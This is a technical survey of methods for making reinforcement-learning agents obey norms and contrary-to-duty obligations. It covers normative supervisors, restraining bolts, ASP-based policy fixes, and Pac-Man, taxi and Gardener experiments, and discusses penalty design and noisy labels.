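The new definition also handles duties that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. Suppose that singing to the bandits counts as negotiating, as unloading does. The old supervisor had to turn the duty to negotiate into duties to perform particular actions, so it would have produced a duty to unload and a duty to sing, and the merchant can't do both at once. The new supervisor only has to check whether the merchant has negotiated, so either action fulfils the duty.

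The agent chooses its action in three stages:

1. It finds the actions with the highest learned norm value.
2. From these, it keeps the actions with the fewest violations in the present state.
3. From these, it takes the action with the highest task value, choosing at random if there is a tie.

When bandits attack the merchant, fighting and unloading tie at the first stage. Fighting counts as two violations and unloading as one, so the second stage leaves only unloading. After training with this method, the merchant unloaded in the first dangerous area and went around the second.

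The learned norm value comes first because it accounts for later violations. Neufeld tested this on a map with four dangerous areas, where avoiding the second area would force the merchant through two more later. The merchant entered the second area and handed over its goods whenever bandits attacked. A supervisor that only compared the violations at each step would have kept it out of the second area and so led it into the two later ones.

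#### What the method minimises

Neufeld proves that this policy minimises what the article calls the expected non-compliance count:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t n_t\right]$$

Here $n_t$ is 1 if the agent breaks any norm at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore gives a discounted count of steps with at least one violation, although the article describes it as an expected count of violations. A step with five violations adds no more than a step with one.

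This can lead the agent to violate a CTD obligation. Suppose unloading keeps the merchant in danger for two steps, while fighting gets it out after one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the count is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ for unloading and 1 for fighting. The first stage then rules out unloading, so the merchant fights, even though fighting breaks two norms at once. The method gave the right result on the published map because fighting and unloading tied there.

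One remedy is to train the norm values on the number of violations at each step. Fighting would then carry a penalty of 2 and unloading 1.9, so the merchant would unload. Neufeld considers graded penalties but objects that the designer would again have to find the right sizes for them. This is a serious problem if the penalties have to compete with task reward. It matters less here because the norms always take priority over task reward, but the designer would still have to decide how much each norm counts relative to the others.

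The first stage also keeps more than one action only if their values are exactly equal, and learned values are estimates. If the merchant's estimate is −0.999 for fighting and −1 for unloading, the first stage keeps only fighting, and the number of violations has no effect. In a game with little randomness, both estimates should settle on the same value. With more randomness, the designer would have to treat values within a small margin of each other as equal, which the published algorithm does not do.

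#### Running the prover in advance

Calling a theorem prover at every step slows training down. But the number of violations depends only on the action and on the labels that the norms mention, so the designer can compute it once for every combination. Neufeld calls the stored result a normative filter. For the pacifist norms it is very small:

| State | Unload | Any other action |
|---|---|---|
| Not in danger | 0 | 0 |
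| In danger, no attack | 1 | 1 |
| In danger and under attack | 1 | 2 |

Building the filter took 484 milliseconds. The merchant then completed 3,000 training games in 21 milliseconds, compared with 4,542 milliseconds when the supervisor called the prover each time. Neufeld reports this as a 99.5 per cent reduction, which excludes the time spent building the filter. If that time is included, the reduction is about 89 per cent for 3,000 games and about a third for 500.

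The filter grows exponentially with the number of labels. Norms that mention 20 labels give $2^{20}$ combinations, so the prover has to run more than a million times for each action. Many of these combinations may never occur in the game, so the designer could leave them out.

### When one violation is worse than another

Counting violations treats them all as equally serious. If one action injures a person and another breaks two parking rules, the supervisor selects the first. The result also depends on how the designer writes the norms, since splitting one rule into two can double its influence. Because the definition counts the things the agent has failed to do, two norms that require the same thing count only once.

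The ranking of rules in defeasible deontic logic decides between a norm that requires $p$ and one that requires $\neg p$, but it doesn't help when two norms are compatible in principle and the agent can't satisfy both in its present situation. Neufeld suggests weighting violations as future work. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), by another group, agents already weigh penalties for breaking rules, but they plan their actions rather than learn them.

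*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) offers a partial solution. Its module also lets through the actions with the fewest violations, but it computes them with answer-set programming, the method Hatschka and colleagues used for Pac-Man. If several actions tie and all of them break a norm, the module can use the designer's ranking of values, such as safety, to compare the values behind those norms. It can also explain its choice by listing the norms each action would break.

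Their test uses a taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Rain may turn into a hurricane. There are two primary obligations, each with a CTD obligation:

- With a passenger on board, the taxi must be at the destination. If it isn't, it must head towards it.
- In a hurricane, the taxi must be at a safe place. If it isn't, it must head towards one.

Suppose the destination is to the east and the shelter is to the west. The taxi breaks two norms either way because it is at neither place. It breaks a third by not heading for the destination if it goes west, or by not heading for the shelter if it goes east. Both directions break three norms, but safety ranks above duty, so the taxi goes west.

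The module uses the values only to break ties. If going west also broke a minor traffic rule, west would mean four violations and east three, so the module would send the taxi east into the hurricane. In this example, the designer can prevent that by adding an exception, as Neufeld and van Berkel do with a permission not to be at the destination during an emergency.

The taxi test measures obedience to CTD obligations over many games, which the merchant and Pac-Man tests did not. The table shows averages over 100 games for an agent that had trained for two million steps:

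| | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Violations: not at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Violations: not heading towards safety | 6.97 | 0 |
| Violations: not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Violations: not heading towards the destination | 0.39 | 0 |
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |

With the module, the taxi never broke either CTD obligation. It still often broke the primary obligations, which it couldn't avoid because it had to travel to reach either place. Deliveries fell sharply, partly because the taxi sometimes waited at a safe place until the game ran out of time.

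### Remembering a debt

A supervisor that checks only the current state has no record of the agent's earlier actions. If the merchant enters the closed part of the forest and then leaves, the current state may no longer show that the merchant owes the warden a payment.

The designer can add the missing information. In two Pac-Man tests, Neufeld and colleagues had the supervisor's description of the state permanently record that Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. In one test, this fact triggered a defeater that lifted the ban on eating ghosts for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. In the other, the defeater lifted the ban only for ghosts of the colour Pac-Man had already eaten, and Pac-Man broke the ban 57 times and ate 68 ghosts. The supervisor can therefore act on a past violation, although these norms remove a duty after a violation instead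 of adding one.

Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards for ghosts also led Pac-Man into more deadlocks. The evidence is weak. Under the plain vegan norm, the same kind of agent ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, and the difference between 43 and 55 could easily be due to chance.

The supervisor could store the fact "owing" from the moment the merchant enters the closed part until the merchant pays. The difficulty is knowing when to require payment. If the merchant has three steps to pay and the rule applies only on the last one, the supervisor may let it walk away from the warden for two steps and then require a payment it can't make.

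The taxi's norms suggest a workaround. The designer can add a norm that requires the merchant to head towards the warden whenever it owes money and isn't there yet. The supervisor can then check progress towards the repair at every step. The designer must also allow enough time for the journey and label the moves that bring the merchant closer to the warden.

If the merchant also trains on the norms, its Q-table needs separate entries for when it is in debt and when it isn't, as in the product of environment and automaton. Defeasible deontic logic can't express duties that extend over time, so the 2024 article leaves them to future work.

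### Planning a way back to compliance

Another option is to let a planner take over after a violation. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, call the result a policy fix. Suppose the agent breaks a norm $\Phi$ at time $t$. A policy fix is a new policy $\pi'$ with the smallest worst-case penalty from then on:

$$\pi' = \arg\min_{\pi''} \; \max_{\sigma} \; \sum_{t' > t} p(\Phi, s_{t'}, t')$$

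Here $\sigma$ ranges over everything that could happen under the policy $\pi''$, and $p$ is the penalty for violating $\Phi$ at a later time $t'$. If several policies have the same worst case, the planner chooses the one closest to the agent's learned preferences. A fix that guarantees no further violations is called strict.

Finding the best policy for an unlimited future takes far too long, so the planner looks only $k$ steps ahead. By default, it makes a new plan at every step, and the agent carries out only the first action of each plan. The designer can let the agent follow a plan for several steps, which saves computing time.

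Adam and Eiter's example is a game called Gardener. The agent has learned to cross a grid to a target as quickly as possible, and it kills any plant or frog it steps on. The designer then adds a norm against killing. Plants don't move, so the planner can steer around them. Frogs move unpredictably, so the planner must check each plan against every possible sequence of frog movements. A plan is safe only if the agent kills no frog in any of them.

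The planner is an answer-set program with weak constraints, like Hatschka and colleagues' encoding, so it can find the least bad plan even when every plan might break a norm. The example program gives frogs the highest priority, then plants, then the agent's learned preferences. With this ranking, the planner can treat one violation as worse than another instead of only counting violations.

A planner that puts norms first may keep the agent from finishing its task. In the frog example, a strict two-step fix prevents killing, but the agent may never reach the target. For such cases, Adam and Eiter define another kind of fix that subtracts the worst-case penalty from the expected reward, which lets the agent take some risks.

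Looking ahead helps with deadlock only if the planner looks far enough. Suppose the merchant has to choose its route three steps before the second dangerous area and can't turn back afterwards. A planner that looks two steps ahead detects no danger on either route, so it chooses the more profitable one, which the merchant prefers. By the time the danger is within two steps, the merchant can no longer avoid it. With a horizon of three steps, the planner would have chosen the other route.

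The same limit applies to debts. The program can carry a fact like "owing" from one step to the next, but a payment due in ten steps doesn't affect a plan that covers only two. The formula also counts only violations after time $t$, so it brings the agent back to compliance but doesn't make it repair the original violation. The designer would have to add the repair as a separate norm.

Unlike the supervisor, the planner needs a model of the environment that lists the possible results of each action, but not their probabilities. Adam and Eiter report that their planner works well even in scenarios that require fast responses. They intend it to be used while the agent retrains under the new norms.

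Adam and Eiter also work at TU Wien, where the work so far on combining this kind of planning with CTD obligations was done. In a thesis there, Schmitt (2025) combines Q-learning with an answer-set planner and tests it on conflicting norms and CTD obligations. The tests use an extended version of FrozenLake, a small grid game, with moving obstacles and actions whose results are uncertain.

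## Do these methods still work with neural networks and larger environments?

FrozenLake and the merchant's forest are small enough for a Q-table, but Pac-Man is not. The maze in the 2026 paper by Neufeld and colleagues is 5 cells by 18 and starts with 55 food pellets. Each pellet is either eaten or still there, which allows up to $2^{55}$ combinations, or about 36 quadrillion, before counting the positions of Pac-Man and the two ghosts. The automata for the norms multiply the number of states again.

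### Automaton states as inputs to a network

A neural network can replace the table. It calculates its estimates from a list of numbers describing the state, so it also gives estimates for states the agent has never visited. Neufeld and colleagues tried two standard ways of training one. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns the probability with which the agent should take each action, and limits how far one update can change the policy. A normative restraining bolt works through the reward, so it can be used with both methods.

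The network receives 83 numbers about the game, such as the positions of the ghosts and of the nearest food. It also receives one number for each state of each automaton, which is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. For the merchant's debt automaton, the two numbers would be 1 and 0 when the merchant is clear, and 0 and 1 when it owes a payment. Ten norms with two-state automata add only 20 inputs, while in a table they could multiply the number of entries by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

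Neural networks have a drawback for duties that follow a violation. A table stores separate values for a merchant in debt and a merchant without one, but a network calculates both from the same weights. What the merchant learns in thousands of games without a debt can therefore change what it does when it has one. This helps in most of the forest, where the best move is the same either way, but it can do harm near the warden, where the best move depends on whether the merchant has a debt.

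### Searching for penalties

Computing exact penalties for two norms on the merchant's map already needed a large server, so it is infeasible for Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues searched for suitable penalties instead. For each set of norms, they ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000 points, using a search program that chose the next combination of penalties based on the results so far. In each trial they trained five policies and had each one play 1,000 games.

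The search needs no model of the environment, but it takes a lot of computing. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core. Training the 500 policies for one set of norms one after another on a single core would take about 2,500 hours, or 15 weeks.

The method also loses some advantages of the ordered bolt. Standard deep-learning libraries lack multi-objective algorithms, so the agent again learns from a single combined reward, and the designer can't switch off one norm after training. In their summary of the 2025 method, Neufeld and colleagues had listed the lack of guarantees and having to retrain the agent when norms change as weaknesses of the plain bolt.

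#### The car that never leaves the garage

To compare trials, the designer needs a score for the behaviour they produce. The ordered bolt ranked norms strictly, but Neufeld and colleagues now argue against this. They give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so under strict priority the car never leaves, however small the risk and whatever its passenger asks for. Schiehl (2023) had already had difficulty with strict priority in a thesis at TU Wien, where the agents obeyed their norms in a simplified Pac-Man but did less well in a more complex version.

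The new score adds up task performance and compliance:

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average return}}{\text{highest possible return}} + \sum_i b^{w(i)} \left(1 - \frac{\text{average violations of norm } i}{\text{most violations possible}}\right)$$

Here $w(i)$ is the rank of norm $i$. More important norms have higher numbers, and two norms may share a rank. The parameter $b$ controls how strict the ranking is. With $b = 1$, every norm counts the same as the task. If $b$ is large enough, the highest-scoring policy is the one that strict priority would choose.

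Suppose one policy commits 3 per cent of the possible violations of the top norm and 40 per cent of those of the lower one, while another commits 5 and 10 per cent. If we leave out the task and set $b = 10$, the first scores $100 \times 0.97 + 10 \times 0.6 = 103$ and the second scores $100 \times 0.95 + 10 \times 0.9 = 104$. The designer would pick the second, which violates the top norm slightly more but the lower one much less. Above $b = 15$, the first policy scores higher.

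Neufeld and colleagues used $b = 10$ and then checked other values on a set of norms that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early but never an orange one. With a higher $b$, compliance with the first norm improved slightly, but Pac-Man ate many more orange ghosts. For this check, they rescored trials from a search that had used $b = 10$. A new search with a higher $b$ might have found better penalties, so strict priority may reduce compliance with the second norm less than this comparison suggests.

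A low $b$ is also risky. If avoiding collisions is the car's only norm, it has weight $b$ and the task has weight 1. With $b = 10$, a car that earns the full task reward with almost a 10 per cent chance of a collision would score higher than one that stays parked. To lower the acceptable chance to 0.1 per cent, the designer would have to set $b$ to 1,000. The choice of $b$ has to reflect how much harm a violation does, and a value that suits Pac-Man would be far too low for a car.

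### Pac-Man eats a ghost and stops

The test of a contrary-to-duty (CTD) obligation uses three norms:

1. Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
2. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
3. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must stop for one turn.

The first norm ranks above the second, so Pac-Man should eat one ghost early, stop for a turn and leave the others alone. Each of the two power pellets lets Pac-Man eat both ghosts, so it can eat up to four in a game.

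After the search, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new policies with the chosen penalties and had each play 10,000 games. Reporting the best results from the search itself would have favoured lucky trials. The table gives averages per game:

| | Norm 1 broken | Ghosts eaten | Norm 3 broken | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, trained without norms | 0.647 | 3.712 | 3.433 | 84% | 1,490 |
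| PPO, trained without norms | 0.727 | 3.644 | 3.388 | 85% | 1,498 |
| DQN, trained on all three | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0 | 77% | 856 |
| PPO, trained on all three | 0.033 | 1.099 | 0.0032 | 90% | 1,030 |

Over 200,000 games, the DQN agents ate about 172,000 ghosts and always stopped afterwards. The PPO agents ate about 220,000 and failed to stop roughly 640 times, or about 0.3% of the time. The agents trained without norms failed to stop after more than 90% of the ghosts they ate. So a neural network can learn a CTD obligation from separate penalties, even in a game with chance and conflicting norms.

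PPO was less exact about norm 2. Eating one ghost is enough to keep norm 1 in a game, and PPO kept it in at most 97 per cent of games, so it ate at least 13 unneeded ghosts per 100 games. DQN's figure of 0.86 is about what one would expect from an agent that eats only one ghost in each game where it keeps norm 1.

The duty to stop is easy, though. Standing still for a turn loses Pac-Man one point, and even the smallest penalty in the search was 50. Pac-Man has to stop immediately, so discounting hardly weakens the penalty. Like the merchant's duty to unload, this duty needs no memory, so the inputs for its automaton never change. The network has to detect from the game features that Pac-Man has just eaten a ghost. Norm 1 also leads to a violation of norm 2 in nearly every game, so the agent often practises stopping.

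The score used in the search is also lenient towards CTD obligations, because it divides the number of violations by the maximum possible rather than by the number of times the duty applied. A policy that eats one ghost and doesn't stop has committed one of four possible violations, so it scores 75 per cent for norm 3 despite violating the duty the only time it applied. Dividing by the number of ghosts eaten would give it zero.

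#### Why did DQN do better with an extra norm?

Without the duty to stop, DQN won only 18 per cent of its games, with an average score of 44, whereas PPO won 82 per cent.

DQN seems to have gone wrong by often avoiding penalties without doing much of its task. It broke norm 1, the duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, in 41 per cent of games, and it ate 0.09 ghosts per game. In at least half of its games, then, Pac-Man avoided both penalties by neither eating a ghost nor breaking the duty to eat one, which is possible only if its score never reached 100. The averages don't show whether it stayed away from the food or died early.

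Adding a duty to stop is very unlikely to have fixed this, since it slightly lowers the agent's return from eating a ghost. The penalties are a more likely cause. Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties separately for each set of norms, both times using PPO, which had done better in preliminary tests. DQN therefore trained with penalties chosen for PPO, and these may have suited it for one set of norms but not the other. Training DQN on both sets with the same penalties for norms 1 and 2 would show whether the penalties caused the difference.

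Another result shows how unreliable the search can be. When retested on the set that forbids only orange ghosts, DQN broke norm 1 in 17 per cent of games and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game with the chosen penalties, compared with 8 per cent and 0.05 with an alternative set of penalties. The search may have chosen penalties that were worse on both norms because five policies per trial are too few to average out luck.

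### How the bolts compare with planning

Two other methods have taught Pac-Man similar norms. In the policy fix, a planner corrects the agent's choices after a violation. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) builds such fixes into the training of a neural network. Both methods handle only norms that the agent must comply with at every moment, so the comparison covers the ban on eating ghosts and the version that allows eating blue ones, but no CTD obligation.

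| | Violations, all ghosts banned | Score | Violations, blue ghosts allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| Bolt with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The bolts did better under the full ban, but the result was closer when Pac-Man was allowed to eat blue ghosts. PPO broke the norm least often but earned less than OFTEN-DEEPRL, partly because it also left most of the blue ghosts uneaten. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that PPO had trouble distinguishing the ghosts.

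The bolts also had more training, and the figures for the other two methods come from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, not from a new run. Results also depend heavily on the maze. In their own tests in a larger maze, Adam and Eiter used policy fixes to cut the number of ghosts eaten under the full ban to about 0.02 per game, roughly a tenth of the figure in the table.

Planning can work on large maps if the planner ignores everything beyond a certain distance from the agent. Adam and Eiter tested this in their Gardener game on a 100-by-100 grid with 250 plants and 250 frogs. The original policy killed an average of 4.0 plants and 2.8 frogs. A planner that considered cells up to three away and looked four steps ahead reduced these averages to 0.96 and 0.78, and took about half a second per step. Looking five cells away and six steps ahead took 6.5 seconds per step for little further gain, killing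 1.02 plants and 0.66 frogs.

They also applied policy fixes to a network router that decides which data to keep in its memory. One norm prohibited keeping low-priority data for too long, and another prohibited discarding high-priority data too soon. In one scenario, violations of the first norm fell from 2,352 to 128. In another, violations of the second fell only from 95 to 88, because so much high-priority data was requested that the router could not keep it all.

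All three methods in the comparison come from TU Wien, and Martin Tappler co-authored both the 2026 bolt paper and OFTEN-DEEPRL. Related work elsewhere includes a Luxembourg dissertation, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), on a complete pipeline for agents with norms. The bolt paper's code and trained models are public, but no other group appears to have published a replication of its experiments by October 2026.

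### Penalties that arrive many steps later

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on images of the game. They converted the images to greyscale, shrank them, and gave the network two at a time so that it could detect movement. The network still received the automaton states as separate numbers, and a predefined labelling function supplied the labels, so the network never had to recognise a violation in an image.

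This worked well for the ban on eating ghosts, which the agents broke 0.0009 times per game. Under the duty to eat a ghost early, with no ban, they missed the deadline in 14 per cent of games and won 65 per cent of games. In the best training run, they missed it in 7 per cent and won 86 per cent. Training failed to produce good policies for the three norm sets that combine this duty with a ban. One of these sets contains the contrary-to-duty obligation, so there is no image-based result for that set.

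Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to delayed penalties. Pac-Man earns ten points for each pellet and loses one for each step, so it needs at least 12 moves to reach 100 points on food alone. If it hasn't eaten a ghost by then, the penalty arrives long after it passed up the chance to eat one. The penalty for eating a ghost arrives immediately. An agent that learns about this penalty first will start to avoid ghosts, and then it rarely tries eating one, even though that would prevent the later penalty.

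A late repair has the same structure. The merchant loses 20 points when it pays the warden, but the 50-point loss it avoids would come only later, at the market. PPO learned the combination of duty and ban from the 83 game features, so a delay doesn't necessarily prevent learning, but it makes training less reliable.

Late repairs also get harder to practise as the agent improves, because an agent that rarely breaks the primary norm rarely owes a repair. DQN learns from a store of recent steps, which held 100,000 in the image tests. A won game takes at least 55 moves, so the store holds at most about 1,800 won games. At 0.0009 ghosts per game, a fully trained agent would eat one or two ghosts across all of them. Random moves during training would add some more, but the network would still have few examples of what to do after eating one. A designer could add examples by starting some training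 games with the merchant already owing a repair.

Another remedy is potential-based reward shaping, which Neufeld and colleagues plan to adapt. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of a game, these extra rewards add up over the whole game to a fixed amount that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best.

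For the merchant, suppose the potential is −30 in debt and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 1$. The merchant now loses an extra 30 points when it enters the closed part and gets them back when the debt ends. If it pays the warden, it immediately gains $30 - 20 = 10$ points instead of losing 20. If it reaches the market without paying, it loses $50 - 30 = 20$. The totals are still 30 points lost with payment and 60 without, but the merchant is now rewarded as soon as it pays. The deposit described earlier works similarly, except that the merchant loses the deposit if it never pays.

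### When the labels are wrong

All these experiments assume every label is correct. A robot would have to get its labels from cameras and other sensors, which make mistakes. Neufeld and colleagues note that wrong labels lead to undeserved or missing penalties, which slow down learning and make the policy worse.

Such mistakes do more harm when the automaton has a memory. In an example from *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. It assigns a 60 per cent chance of gold to a cell that contains pyrite. If it treats anything above 50 per cent as true, it records that it has gold as soon as it digs there, and the error carries over into every later state of the reward machine.

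A merchant that mistakes a passer-by for the warden could cancel its own debt in the same way. It could also acquire debts it shouldn't have. If a sensor wrongly reports "enter" on 1 per cent of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in a 100-step game is 63 per cent. Each false report under a punctual norm brings one undeserved penalty and has no further effect, but under a norm with a debt, the merchant goes on owing until it pays or the debt lapses.

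The robot could instead keep a probability for each state of the machine. Li and colleagues show that these probabilities can be wrong if the robot treats repeated observations as independent. If it digs five times in the doubtful cell and counts each dig as a separate 60 per cent chance, it calculates a $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99 per cent, chance of having found gold. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, and the extra digs reveal nothing new. Li and colleagues get better estimates from a model that predicts the machine's state directly from everything the robot has observed so far. Their agents receive correct rewards during training and lack correct labels only afterwards. For norms, the designer would therefore have to detect violations reliably in training but not in use.

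In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) learn the reward machine itself from unreliable labels. Their agent also keeps probabilities for the machine's states and trains with PPO. It did about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than a network that had to learn its own memory of past events.

Both papers come from outside TU Wien and test their methods on ordinary tasks, not norms. To use the second method for norms, a designer would need to choose carefully when training games end. The machines that Parac and colleagues learn have a rejecting state for unrecoverable failures, and any game that ends before the agent reaches the goal counts as one. If the designer ends each training game at the first violation, the learned machine will move to the rejecting state at that point, and the agent will again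 have no guidance afterwards.
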